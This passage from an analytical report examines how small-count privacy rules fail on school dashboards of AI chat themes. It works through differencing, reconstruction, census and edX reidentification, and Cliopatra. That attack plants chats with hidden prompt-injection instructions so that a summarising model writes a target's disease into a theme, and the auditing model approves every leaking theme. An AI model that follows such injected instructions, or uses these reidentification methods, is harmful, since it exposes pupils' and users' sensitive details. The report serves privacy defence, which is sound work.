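No similar argument leads to a minimum of five or ten. Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, traces the use of ten partly to a laboratory at Britain's statistics agency, where approved researchers analyse confidential records. In 2003 the laboratory raised its minimum from three to ten. Its staff had run simulations, now lost, in which the chance of exposing someone by comparing tables became negligible once the minimum passed five. Ten was high enough to stop questions about such comparisons, and the researchers would accept it. Other laboratories then chose ten too, and Ritchie could find no reasons of their own for doing so.

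Official practice varies accordingly:

- The Department for Education uses ten in the same laboratory's successor because it suits many datasets and is easy to check. The owner of a dataset may ask for a higher or lower number.
- Secure research facilities in the British public sector use anything from three to thirty, according to Ritchie.
- In early 2010, as the National Center for Education Statistics found, 39 American states had a minimum of 10, another 7 had a minimum of 5, and 5 went higher, up to 30. (The count includes the District of Columbia.)
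- OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised the minimum to seven for a British platform that holds health records, and began to require rounding as well.

Minimum group sizes vary in American schools for reasons besides privacy. The Center for Assessment's *Guidance for Addressing N-Size in School Accountability and Reporting Systems* lists three aims: privacy, reliable figures, and the inclusion of as many groups of pupils as possible. A high minimum helps with privacy and reliability but leaves out more groups, so a school with eight disabled pupils would report nothing about them.

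A higher threshold usually hides more, but Ritchie found in simulations that it can sometimes raise the risk. A reader may be able to work out each extra hidden count from a second table. A threshold of ten doesn't correspond to a fixed chance of recognising a child, because that chance depends on what the reader already knows.

### What the threshold counts

"A minimum of ten" can refer to the size of the group or to the number of people in it with some characteristic. The minimums in OpenAI's comparison of departments and in Microsoft's Copilot Dashboard apply to group size. Year 9 has 24 pupils, so it would meet a minimum of that kind and the report would still show the count of 3.

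A brief from the National Center for Education Statistics gives the example of a school with ten Hispanic pupils in the fourth grade. The group just meets a minimum size of ten, so the school publishes its maths results, with four pupils at the lowest level, five at the next and one at "proficient". The parents of that one child can then tell that the other nine scored below proficient. The brief therefore recommends a second minimum for the number of pupils in each category, and notes that agencies commonly set it at three or five.

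A threshold must also count people rather than events. The Government Analysis Function points out that a table with four hospital admissions may describe one patient admitted four times. Suppose one of the three Year 9 pupils wrote 12 of their 14 "wellbeing" chats. A dashboard with a threshold of ten chats would show the total, or a theme based on those chats, and the theme would mostly be about one child. Mehta's threshold of 25 had this flaw because it counted conversations, whereas Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts.

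Counts of deflections are especially prone to this problem because one person can account for many of them. A boy whose question about vaping triggers the filter may reword it nine times, and the screen then shows ten deflected prompts about drugs. Rounding does not help. In the Government Analysis Function's example, all 17 events in a count involve the same medical practitioner, so rounding to 15 still leaves a figure about one person.

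Even when everyone counted is a different person, some of them may be connected. The same guidance warns about tables in which several people come from one household. If two of the three pupils in Year 9 are twins, a reader who identifies one will probably identify the other.

### Utah's rule, band by band

A full set of rules is harder to get right than a single minimum group size, as the privacy policy for the Utah State Board of Education's *School Safety Dashboard* illustrates. State law requires the board to display school safety data by 1 July 2028, but the dashboard is still a proposal. A board memo with attachments from July 2026 asks members to approve its required contents. The proposals cover bullying, discipline, absence and police action rather than AI chats, but the counts at any one school will often be just as small.

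The policy withholds the number of pupils in each group. Results for a group of ten or fewer appear only as "N<10". Other groups get percentages, which the policy makes less precise for smaller groups.

| Pupils in the group | Lowest figures shown as | Highest figures shown as | Figures in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 19 | 20% or less | 80% or more | ranges such as 30–39% |
| 20 to 39 | 10% or less | 90% or more | ranges such as 11–19% |
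| 40 to 99 | 5% or less | 95% or more | no ranges |
| 100 to 299 | 2% or less | 98% or more | no ranges |
| 300 or more | 1% or less | 99% or more | no ranges |

The bands closely resemble those that the National Center for Education Statistics recommended in 2010. They get coarser as groups shrink because each pupil makes up a larger share. In a group of ten, "20% or less" covers zero to two pupils. In a group of 300, "1% or less" covers zero to three.

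At the fictional school, Year 7 would show 50–59%, Year 8 60–69%, Year 9 11–19% and Year 10 40–49%. Anyone who knows that Year 9 has 24 pupils can work out that the count is 3 or 4, because 2 pupils would be 8.3% and 5 would be 20.8%. Withholding the group's size does not prevent this when pupils can count their classmates.

The whole school has 96 pupils, and the policy does not blur mid-range percentages for groups in that size band. If the dashboard shows whole percentages, the school's figure is 43%, which can only mean 41 pupils. The ranges for the year groups allow counts of 12 to 14, 15 or 16, 3 or 4, and 10 or 11. The lowest counts add up to 40, so exactly one year group must be one above its lowest value. Year 9's count is therefore 3 in three of the four possible combinations. Under the 2010 brief, the dashboard would show the school's figure as a five-point range, 40–44%, which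 would prevent this last step.

Utah also moved a boundary by one pupil. The 2010 brief puts a group of 20 in the coarser band, where every figure up to 20% is reported the same way, but Utah puts it in the next band up. In a group of 20, two pupils are 10% and four are 20%, so "11–19%" can only mean three pupils.

The policy is inconsistent about groups of exactly ten students. One line hides the results of groups with "10 or fewer" students, and a later line sets the percentage ranges for groups of "10 or more". If the dashboard hides a group of ten, its label "N<10" is false. If it uses the ranges and three of the ten students had been bullied, it shows "30–39%", which reveals the exact count because four students would be 40% and two would be 20%.

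The policy also lacks complementary suppression, which is a problem for schools of any size. Suppose eight of the 96 pupils joined the school during the year, Oksana among them, and three of the eight had "wellbeing" chats. The dashboard shows "N<10" for the newcomers, 43% for the whole school and 43% for the other 88 pupils. Those percentages correspond to 41 and 38 pupils, so a reader can work out that three newcomers had such chats. The 2010 brief would have hidden the figure for the 88 as well.

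Read literally, the policy applies its ranges only where at least one group has ten or fewer pupils. Each of the four year groups has 24 pupils, so the school could print exact percentages. The board presumably intends the ranges to apply everywhere, but a vendor's software might follow the literal wording.

### How much of the screen goes blank

The table below shows what readers of the school's dashboard would see under each rule. A dash marks a hidden figure.

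| Rule | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Whole school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide counts below 3, or groups with fewer than 10 members | 12 | 15 | 3 | 11 | 41 |
| Hide counts below 5 or 10, and the next smallest | 12 | 15 | – | – | 41 |
| Hide counts below 10 and adjust the total | 12 | 15 | – | 11 | 38 |
| Hide counts below 10 and round the rest to 5 | 10 | 15 | – | 10 | 40 |
| Utah's ranges | 50–59% | 60–69% | 11–19% | 40–49% | 43% |
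| Hide counts below 30 | – | – | – | – | 41 |
| Hide counts below 100 | – | – | – | – | – |

Most of these rules still let the school see some counts, but only because "wellbeing" is a broad label that covers 41 of the 96 pupils. Suppose nine pupils had chats labelled "drugs", two or three in each year group. A threshold of five would hide the count for every year group and show only the total of nine. A threshold of ten would hide the total too. Splitting the counts for a broad label into smaller groups also hides more of them. If each year group has 12 girls and 12 boys, a threshold of ten would show the count for girls in a year group only if at least ten of the 12 had had a chat with that label.

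Published examples show similar losses. In a table of women's benefit claims by age, the Government Analysis Function had to hide 9 of 12 inner cells to protect a few small ones, and concluded that "little useful information remains". The National Center for Education Statistics describes a third grade with 30 pupils, of whom 27 are White, two are Native American and one is Black. Complementary suppression hides the results of all 27 White pupils to protect the other three. The same happens with income and special educational support, and seven of the table's ten rows are left blank.

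The Department for Education does not let researchers publish any figure for a single school about children in need (those who receive help from social services) or children currently in care, however large the group. A school that followed this example would give its governors no breakdown of "wellbeing" chats and leave the subject to the counsellor.

Some institutions have moved away from fixed minimum group sizes. RCPCH's *Managing data disclosure risks in public reports and dashboards*, from the British professional body for children's doctors, replaced a blanket rule that hid any result linked to fewer than five people. Staff now assess each dataset and its presentation. With care, they can do this for an annual report, but they can hardly do it for a dashboard that generates a new table whenever someone picks another course or date.

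Suppression is also hard to apply on interactive dashboards. For each new view, the software would have to choose a second count to hide, so that the reader could not work out the hidden numbers by comparing that view with earlier ones. Siegl (2026), in *Privacy Enhancing Technologies for State Education Agencies*, notes that traditional methods were not designed for ongoing interactive analysis. He recommends newer techniques, including differential privacy, which adds random noise to the figures, but warns that this noise distorts small groups the most. For the smallest counts, he thinks hiding the number may still be easier to defend, as long as the institution also controls who can see the data.

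## How hidden counts and small groups are worked out

Complementary suppression protects the Year 9 count of 3 only within a single table. A reader may still work out a correctly hidden figure by comparing several tables or using outside knowledge about the pupils.

### Comparing one week with the next

Suppose the dashboard shows how many pupils have had a "wellbeing" chat so far this term. It hides the counts for Years 9 and 10, and shows 12 for Year 7, 15 for Year 8 and 41 for the whole school. The next week a boy called Daniel joins Year 10. The total rises to 42, while the figures for Years 7 and 8 stay the same.

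Statisticians call this differencing, which means comparing two releases to learn about the few people counted in one but not the other. Here the extra pupil must be in Year 9 or Year 10, and Daniel is the only new pupil in those years. The chat could still have been someone else's, because 34 other pupils in those years had not yet had one, and any of them might have had their first that week. But if the total had been 41 for a month before Daniel arrived, most teachers would suspect the chat was his.

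Comparing the totals before and after a pupil leaves can prove that the pupil was counted. Suppose the dashboard drops leavers from its figures, and the total falls from 41 to 40 on the day a girl moves away. New chats can only raise the total, so she must have been one of the 41.

Rounding to the nearest five hides most changes of one pupil, since 41 and 42 both appear as 40. But a rise from 42 to 43 changes the displayed count from 40 to 45. A reader who knows that only one pupil was added that week can then work out that the exact total is 43.

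Anthropic avoids the problem in its research by drawing a new random sample for each study, from that study's own time window. It says it would reassess the risk if it ever ran several studies on one sample or followed users over time. A school dashboard, by contrast, follows the same pupils every week and usually covers all their chats.

### Changing the filters

Suppose a governor can use the dashboard's filters but cannot open any chats. The software shows a figure only for groups of at least ten pupils, the kind of minimum that OpenAI and Microsoft apply to departments. Oksana is the only girl in Year 9 who receives language support. The governor filters by year, then sex, then language support.

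| Filters selected | Pupils in the group | Pupils with "wellbeing" chats |
|---|---|---|
| Year 9 | 24 | 3 |
| Year 9, girls | 12 | 3 |
| Year 9, girls, no language support | 11 | 2 |

All three groups are large enough for the software to show. The last two differ by one girl, Oksana, and by one pupil with a "wellbeing" chat, so she had such a chat. The software would have hidden a group containing only her, but the governor could work this out without one. The first two rows also show that no Year 9 boy had a "wellbeing" chat.

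A threshold of ten on the count itself would hide every row, but the same subtraction works on larger groups. Oksana is the only girl among the four pupils in the school who receive language support. If 22 of the school's 48 girls had "wellbeing" chats, and 21 of the 47 girls without language support did, both counts pass the threshold, and subtracting one from the other again shows that Oksana had a "wellbeing" chat.

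The software could refuse any view that differs from another by only a few pupils, but it would have to compare many views. With four year groups, two sexes and two kinds of language support, plus an "all" option for each, the governor can choose from 45 views, which make 990 pairs. Adding a choice of 12 separate weeks or the whole term raises this to 585 views and 170,820 pairs. The software would also need to track what everyone has seen, because two governors could each open one view and compare the results.

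### When everyone in the group has the same answer

Eleven pupils attend the school's weekly lunch group for pupils who have moved from abroad. All 11 have had chats that the system placed under the theme "immigration worries". When filtered by lunch group, the dashboard shows the theme with a count of 11. This passes a threshold of ten, whether the rule applies to group size or to the count.

Any reader who has walked past the room at lunchtime now knows what each of the 11 children has been asking a chatbot about, without doing any subtraction or linking any chat to a particular child. One of the children may have parents whose visas have expired.

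Top coding helps very little. If the dashboard shows "90% or more" for a group of 11, then 10 or 11 members must have immigration worries. Utah's coarser band for groups of this size, "80% or more", allows 9, 10 or 11. Even with that band, a classmate who assumes that any given member has immigration worries would be right at least 82% of the time.

A stricter rule, called l-diversity, requires each group to contain several different answers. If the minimum is two, a group of ten people who share an answer would meet it once a newcomer who asked only about football joined. Anyone who guessed the shared answer for each of the 11 members would still be right ten times out of 11.

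### What classmates and staff already know

Suppose the governors' report gives the Year 9 count as 3 and includes a heat map of the hours when the chats took place. Maya, one of the three, knows that her friend Ellie is another, so she has one classmate left to identify.

The heat map shows a chat at 9 p.m. on the evening of the school concert. Maya and Ellie were in the audience, so it wasn't theirs. Of the other 22 pupils, 18 were on stage, two were sitting next to Maya and one was in hospital, which leaves only Oksana.

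The facts that Maya used to rule people out all came from outside the dashboard, and no vendor could have listed them in advance. Staff have more such facts in attendance registers, seating plans and notes about pupils' welfare. A counsellor who has already spoken to two of the three pupils needs to identify only the third.

Raising the threshold makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. A count of ten people gives little protection against a reader who already knows about nine of them. This is unlikely for an ordinary topic, but more likely when a group of friends all use the chatbot to talk about the same problem.

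### Solving for the hidden numbers

Differencing uses two figures at a time. A reader who combines more of them can sometimes find values that no pair would reveal.

The four pupils with language support are Oksana, Amir, Luca and Marek. Each takes three of the school's four optional subjects. The dashboard shows the number of "wellbeing" chats for any group with at least three pupils and ten chats. For pupils with language support, it gives 11 chats in art, 14 in music, 13 in drama and 10 in computing. Any classmate knows who takes what, and can write four equations using the pupils' initials:

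- Art: O + A + L = 11
- Music: O + A + M = 14
- Drama: O + L + M = 13
- Computing: A + L + M = 10

Each pupil appears three times, so adding the equations gives 3 × (O + A + L + M) = 48, and the four pupils had 16 chats in total. Oksana is the only one who doesn't take computing, so she had 16 − 10 = 6. The same subtraction gives 3 for Amir, 2 for Luca and 5 for Marek.

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this kind of attack, called reconstruction, can work even when the published figures are slightly wrong. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof. The proof assumes that each person has a secret that is either yes or no, and that the attacker knows everything else about them. The attacker can ask only how many people with certain characteristics have a "yes".

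Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group of the 24 pupils in Year 8, which takes about 16.8 million questions, and every answer is wrong by at most 5% of the year group, or 1.2 pupils. The attacker then picks any list of yeses and noes consistent with all the answers.

That list can be wrong about at most four pupils. If it were wrong about five, at least three of the errors would be in the same direction, for example three pupils listed as "no" who were really "yes". The attacker has already asked for the count among exactly those three. The true count is 3 and the list gives 0, but no published answer can be within 1.2 of both, so the attacker would have ruled the list out.

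The attacker is right about at least 20 of the 24 pupils. In Year 8, where 15 pupils had "wellbeing" chats, guessing "yes" for everybody would be right about only 15. In Year 9, guessing "no" for everybody would be right about 21, so a guarantee of 20 would be no better than guessing. But if the answers are exact, as they are on an ordinary dashboard, the attacker learns exactly which pupils in both year groups had "wellbeing" chats.

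Nobody will ask 16.8 million questions, but Dinur and Nissim also found an attack that needs far fewer. The number of questions only has to grow in proportion to the number of people, and a computer can quickly work out the secrets from the answers if their errors are well below the square root of the number of people. For a school of 96 pupils, the square root is about 10, while rounding to the nearest five changes a count by at most 2. The theorem doesn't give exact numbers for so small a school, but it gives no reason to rely on rounding if staff can look at hundreds of views.

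This attack is possible with questions that combine characteristics, such as how many people have blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, but not with a single table of counts by year group. Dashboard filters are designed to answer questions of this kind.

*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* also warns that stopping reconstruction doesn't guarantee privacy. If the school based its figures on a random half of the pupils, nobody could reconstruct the other half's data, but the figures could still expose everyone in the half it used.

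### Rebuilding the 2010 census

The US Census Bureau tested reconstruction on its own figures from the 2010 census, which counted 308,745,538 people. It had published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. Some blocks had only one resident. To protect privacy, the Bureau had exchanged the locations of some households before compiling the tables, a method called swapping.

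*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 sets of tables to work out each resident's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table showed that the person was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. A block in Alabama had 16 residents, and software found only one list of people that fitted all the block's tables.

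The software also checked whether more than one list could fit each block. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list fit. Those lists matched the Bureau's confidential file, after swapping, except that they gave ages in bands for adults over 21. An attacker could run the same check with public data and learn which lists were correct.

The lists have no names, so Abowd and colleagues tried to add them from marketing data the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010. They matched 166 million people, and 68 million of the matches (41%) were correct in every detail. When they used addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself, they found 268 million matches, and 78% were correct.

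Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, rejected an earlier version of the results, in which the Bureau said it could reidentify 179 million people. He argued that a practically infinite number of lists could fit the published tables, and that each would give people different identities. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, argued that rebuilding records and reidentifying people are separate steps, and that the Bureau exaggerates the risk of reidentification if it measures that risk by how well it can rebuild the records. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) points out that only 57% of the records were unique on the five details, so many of the correct rows describe more than one person.

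Guessing that everyone in a block had its most common race and ethnicity would have been correct for 46% of the people matched with the marketing data, while the reconstruction was correct for 41%.

Abowd and colleagues accept this figure but say it is the wrong comparison. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents are White, so anyone can guess a resident's race with that much confidence, even if the resident never returned the census form. The Bureau counts an inference about a person as a breach only if it depends on that person's own answers being in the tables.

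They therefore looked at people whose race or ethnicity is hard to guess. These 3.4 million people had a different race or ethnicity from most of their block, were the only person there of their sex and age band, and lived in a block with only one possible list of residents. Using the census's own ages and addresses, the attack matched 2.4 million and got the race and ethnicity right for 95% of them. Guessing the most common answer was right for 2.5%, and guessing in proportion to the block's make-up was right for 20%. With the marketing data, the attack was right about 560,000 people, again 95% of those it matched.

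Much of Muralidhar's objection fails because 97 million people live in blocks with a single solution. But the critics are right that the larger totals are a poor measure of the harm, because guessing would have produced many of the same results. With data an attacker could have bought in 2010, the clearest cases came to about one American in 550. A fuller attack might find more, since the researchers used only some of the tables and didn't try to work out who lived with whom.

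*Escalation of Commitment* (2024), another critique, notes that for most blocks a few tables are enough, and that reconstruction then amounts to writing out a list of residents. Abowd and colleagues think this simplicity makes the attack more worrying, because more people could carry it out. The two sides also agree on some points. Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer argue that traditional methods, properly used, would prevent reconstruction, and that the size of the area for which an agency publishes exact counts matters even more than the method. Many census blocks have about as many people as Year 9. The attack most reliably finds people who differ from those around them, as Oksana differs from her classmates.

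The Bureau's definition of a breach works less well for the newcomers' lunch group. Without Oksana's chats, the dashboard would show 10 out of 11, and a reader would still guess correctly about her. By the Bureau's definition, most of what the reader learns is about the group. A statistics office exists to publish facts about groups, but this group is 11 children, and the fact could harm each of them.

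For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau added random noise to its figures. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, ruled out noise in favour of merging, rounding and ranges, with suppression as a last resort. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues that merged totals can also reveal information about people. In her example, a county has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Officials merge the staff numbers so that no firm's figure appears alone, but readers can still learn confidential information by combining the totals.

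### Finding edX students on LinkedIn

Some institutions release a row of data about each person instead of summary tables. In 2014 Harvard and MIT published records of 476,532 students who had taken their online courses on the edX platform. Each record gave the student's gender, year of birth, country and level of education, where known. It also listed their courses, grades, certificates and number of forum posts.

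The universities had removed usernames and applied k-anonymity, which requires each record to match at least k − 1 others on a chosen set of details. They set k at five, based on U.S. Department of Education guidance about minimums of three, five and ten. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that these steps did not protect everyone in the data.

The universities had checked 17 sets of details separately. Sixteen covered one course each and included the student's gender, year of birth, country and forum posts. The other was the full list of courses a student had taken. When Cohen combined all 17, 33,925 students (7.1%) had a unique record. Many students had left details blank, so some of these records might not really be unique, but 9,125 were unique whatever the missing details might be.

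Even the list of courses alone singled out 245 students. The universities had made sure that at least five students shared each list, but then deleted some records while protecting other details. This left some students as the only ones with their list.

The universities hadn't treated certificates or level of education as identifying, although people put both on LinkedIn. Cohen picked 135 students who were easy to tell apart by their certificates and at most one other detail, and who had not completed at least one course. He paid $119.95 for a month of LinkedIn's recruiting service, searched by hand for people with the same certificates, and found three of the students. Their profiles listed the courses they had passed, and the dataset showed that each had also failed to finish one.

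Cohen is 90–95% confident in these matches. He couldn't check them because his university's ethics board told him not to contact the students. After he reported the first match, Harvard and MIT replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted version.

Three out of 135 is a low rate, especially since Cohen chose students who were easy to single out. But he worked by hand and could see only some LinkedIn profiles. A language model with web search could now do much of that work, as Li's experiment with scientists' interviews suggests.

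People who knew the students could have identified many more, and at a school nearly every reader is an acquaintance or a classmate. An employer could have used CVs to match 732 students to their records with certainty. An acquaintance who knew a student's gender, year of birth, location and courses could have done so for 7,108. Classmates could also count each other's forum posts, and those counts alone were enough to identify 120 students. For each of these students, between 23 and 70 classmates had seen enough posts to identify them.

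Cohen also proved that hiding as little as possible can reveal what was hidden. Suppose each row describes a pupil and must match at least one other row, and the software replaces an entry with a star only when it has to. If two otherwise identical rows both have a star under "language support", one pupil must receive it and the other must not, because matching entries would not have needed stars. The proof uses specially constructed data, and Cohen knows of no common software that is guaranteed to hide as little as possible. The proof is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the method than of how often real data would leak.

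### Anthropic's rule in a class of 24

In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic accepts that readers can sometimes work out a count it has hidden. It gives the example of 100 conversations sorted by how frustrated the user was. If the report shows 70% "low" and 29% "medium", the one remaining conversation must be "high".

Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it helps somebody link a person to their use of Claude, learn something sensitive about an identifiable person or small group, or uncover an organisation's private activity. This standard makes sense for Anthropic's own research, because nobody has a list of the people behind the 100 conversations, so a reader who learns that one of them was very frustrated learns nothing about anyone in particular.

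Suppose a school dashboard sorts the 24 pupils in Year 9 by how worrying their chats about self-harm were. It shows 71% as "low" and 25% as "medium", and hides the figure for "high". Those percentages can only be 17 and 6 pupils, so one pupil is rated "high". The reader has a class list, so they know that pupil is one of 24 named children.

By Anthropic's own standard, this already seems serious. Under that standard, an attack can succeed without singling out one person, and how few candidates is too few depends on the topic. In its example, narrowing a theme about swimming to twenty real people is much less of a concern than narrowing a theme about ending a romantic relationship to the same twenty. A theme about self-harm in a class of 24 is closer to the relationship example.

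The reader may also be able to narrow the 24 down further. Anthropic assumes that an attacker is an outsider who can use anything the public could find, such as news archives, social media and public records. A tutor also has inside knowledge, and may only need to remember who has stopped coming to PE.

If the hidden category were "asked about football", recovering the count would do no harm, even in a class of 24. A school could therefore follow Anthropic's rule for harmless topics. For sensitive topics, it would have to hide the whole breakdown, because if it hid only the "high" count, any pupil could work it out by subtracting 17 and 6 from 24.

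## Planted conversations that draw out another person's details

Differencing and reconstruction work on figures that a dashboard already shows, but pupils can also change those figures because they write the chats behind them. Suppose the school hides counts below ten, including a count of 3 "wellbeing" chats in Year 9. Seven other pupils in the year each ask the chatbot about exam stress, and the system labels their chats "wellbeing". The count rises to 10, so the dashboard shows it. Any of the seven who sees it can subtract their group's seven chats and recover the 3.

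The seven chats are planted conversations, meaning that somebody entered them to influence what the system reveals about other people's chats.

### A crowd of fake users

In a Sybil attack, one person poses as many. *Conscript Your Friends into Larger Anonymity Sets with JavaScript* (2013) describes the extreme case, in which the attacker poses as every user but one. An anonymous messaging service waits until it has, say, ten messages before it releases any, so that each author can hide among ten. If an attacker sends nine of them, the attacker knows that the tenth came from the only genuine user.

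Davidson, Genereux and colleagues (2021), in *STAR*, designed a system that lets a software company see a piece of usage data only if enough users have sent the same value. They call Sybil attacks unavoidable in any system built on a threshold. Their design limits the time an attacker has but does not try to prevent the attack.

A system that groups people by similarity is harder to attack, because the fake users have to be placed in the target's group. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) showed how to attack FLoC, a Google scheme that sorted web users into groups with similar browsing histories. The attacker finds out which group the target is in and invents users whose histories put them in the same group. FLoC then splits the enlarged group, and the attacker repeats the process on the part that contains the target. In a small example, the target ends up alone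 with two fake users, whose invented histories roughly match the target's real one.

### How Cliopatra works

Annamalai and colleagues adapted the idea to Clio in their attack Cliopatra, described in a paper that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference accepted in 2026. The attacker wants to learn which of 47 diseases a particular person mentioned to a chatbot, and already knows the person's age, sex and one symptom, as a friend might. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and its minimum group size, can open accounts with the chatbot, and can read the finished themes.

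The attacker writes a chat about a patient with the target's age, sex and symptom. The first model often leaves such details in the facet, so the planted chat and the target's chat get similar embeddings, and k-means tends to put them in the same group.

The planted chat also contains instructions for the models that process it. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the text it summarises in the same form, so it may follow a command hidden in the text. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The hidden commands make the first model copy them into the facet, and then make the theme-writing model include any medical history it finds in the group.

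The attacker enters one copy fewer than the minimum group size, so 49 copies if the minimum is 50 chats. If the target's chat is grouped with them, the group reaches 50 and the system publishes a theme. Otherwise the system discards the group. A threshold of 50 should hide the target among 49 other people, but the attacker wrote all 49 other chats. None of them names a disease, so any disease in the theme must have come from the target.

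### What the attack recovered

Annamalai and colleagues ran their copy of Clio separately for each of the 100 synthetic medical chats. Each run included 1,000 conversations from WildChat, one patient's chat and the planted copies. They repeated this with each of the four model families.

An attacker could also just guess the disease. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the right one from the list for 22 of the 100 patients when given only each patient's age, sex and one symptom. The table shows the attack's results, also out of 100.

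| Patients, out of 100 | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat joined the planted group | 89 | 46 | 52 | 43 |
| Disease correct, using a keyword search and guessing if it failed | 71 | 37 | 37 | 34 |
| Disease correct, using a language model to read the themes | 81 | 44 | 42 | 39 |
| Keyword search gave an answer, with no guessing | 65 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
| That answer was correct | 64 | 19 | 20 | 17 |

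The paper's headline figure, "up to 65%", is the share of patients for whom the keyword search gave an answer when Clio ran on Qwen. The share was 17% for Claude, the model family that Anthropic uses. The other 17 correct answers for Claude in the second row came from guessing. When the researchers improved the guesser by showing it an example of each disease, the guesser was right for 36 patients and the attack on Claude was right for 44.

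More seriously, the answers were almost always right when the attacker could abstain. Across the four families, the keyword search gave 121 answers, and only one was wrong, because a Qwen model had written a different disease into the facet. An attacker who finds a disease in the theme therefore has good reason to be certain of it, which guessing from symptoms would not allow.

The synthetic chats probably made the attack easier, because the researchers instructed the model that wrote them to mention the patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history every time. Real users often leave some of this out.

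In a smaller test on programming chats, the attack recovered 56 of 100 API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to online services. In the other 44 chats, the first model had left the key out of the facet, so the attack could not extract it. The test chats included a request for the key to appear unaltered, which will have helped the attacker.

In its larger experiments, the team gave the attacker five symptoms instead of one. With Claude models, the attacker abstained for 74% of patients when the pool had 1,000 WildChat conversations, 92% when it had 10,000, and 98% when it had 100,000. In a bigger pool, the target's chat is more likely to be more similar to other conversations than to the planted ones, so it is grouped with those instead.

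At the largest size, the attacker still identified the diseases of the remaining 2% without error, while guessing would have been right about 53% of the time. That 2% is only two patients out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy system should protect everyone in it, so even a few certain disclosures count as a failure.

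### Why the auditing model found nothing wrong

Clio's auditing model approved all 163 themes that revealed a disease. The auditor came from the same model family as the rest of the system. The researchers also tried Claude Sonnet 4.5, in case a stronger model would do better, but it approved them all too.

These themes were not disguised. The team also built a version of the attack that makes the theme look like a request for help with a paper on an unrelated medical subject, with the target's disease included in the title. With Claude models, the attacker could still read 25 in 100 diseases, compared with 26 in the undisguised version. Age, sex or symptoms appeared in about 15% of the disguised themes, compared with all of the undisguised ones.

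Anthropic had tested the auditor on obvious details such as addresses, which Cliopatra's themes do not contain. The auditor's instructions also separate how sensitive a text is from how identifiable it is. They include an example summary about a user's severe suicidal thoughts and give 5 as the correct score. That score is reasonable for a summary that could describe any of millions of users, but not for one in a report on Year 9.

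Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation*, offer a reason to expect this from any model in the auditor's position. They had 13 language models and 677 people rate how private 250 texts were, including medical questions, emails and Reddit posts. People disagreed a good deal, and the models agreed with the average human rating much better than individual people agreed with each other. A model can therefore stand in for an average stranger who judges a text by its content alone, but not necessarily for the Year 9 tutor or an attacker who knows the target's symptoms.

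*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) takes an approach that suits a school better. The auditor specifies an attacker and what that attacker knows, then works out which people the attacker could not rule out as the subject of the text. If a million people remain, the attacker is very unsure. The result depends on the attacker the auditor chooses, so a vendor who assumed the attacker was a stranger would still get a reassuring result for a theme that any classmate could link to a particular student.

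### Anthropic's case

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic before publishing. They write that the company questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the risk. Anthropic was exploring better filters for sensitive details in both the facets and the themes, and limits on who could use Clio.

In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic describes the attacker it tries to defend against as an outsider who works only from what the company publishes but knows the method well. It assumes the attacker has prompts very close to the real ones, the researchers' questions, the rules for including conversations, the number of conversations in the sample and the length of the period they came from. It does not rely on keeping these details secret, which is sound security practice.

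Anthropic also considered planted conversations and judged them possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes the sampling period only after a study, so an attacker would not know when to plant chats or what question the researchers were asking. The chats would have to be picked in a random sample from a very large volume of traffic, form a group big enough to meet the minimums, and get past the auditing model and the staff who read every theme. Anthropic argues that a successful attack would only shift a few abstract labels.

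Random sampling is the strongest of these arguments. If a study samples one conversation in 100, an attacker would have to plant about 4,900 chats to get 49 into the sample. That is feasible, but if the target wrote only one relevant chat, it has a 1% chance of being sampled, however many chats the attacker plants.

Sampling also prevents the attacker from bringing the group to exactly one chat below the minimum, so the attacker has to plant too many. The extra chats make the target's facet less likely to be read, because the model that writes the theme reads only 50 facets from the group. With 1,000 planted chats in the group, the target's facet has about a 5% chance of being among them. In the researchers' test with 1,000 planted chats and 100,000 WildChat conversations, 9 of the 100 targets joined the planted group on Claude models. At that rate, the model would read the target's facet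 in fewer than one case in 200, even if every target were in the sample.

The other arguments are weaker. Copies of the same chat group together easily, so the attack can use them to reach the minimum number of chats. The auditing model let every leaking theme through. Human reviewers might do better, since they redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the written themes in the three 2026 studies. But Annamalai and colleagues tested their disguise by counting personal details and did not show the themes to reviewers, so nobody knows how often it would fool a person.

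Anthropic also understates what an attacker could gain. Its appendix describes an attacker who plants chats to push the target into a small group, but it does not mention hiding instructions in those chats. In Cliopatra, these instructions lead the system to name a disease instead of giving a vague label.

### What the outside audit tested

The auditors belong to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which was called the Computational Privacy Group until November 2025. The lab attacks systems to find their weaknesses. It had already worked on prompt injection and on attacks against databases that answer only statistical questions, which was good preparation for Cliopatra.

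But Anthropic had the auditors work from the finished themes, after the conversations had been sampled and grouped, so they could not plant conversations of their own. They identified no one, which is good evidence that the published themes are safe from people who only read them, but no evidence about an attacker who writes chats during the sampling.

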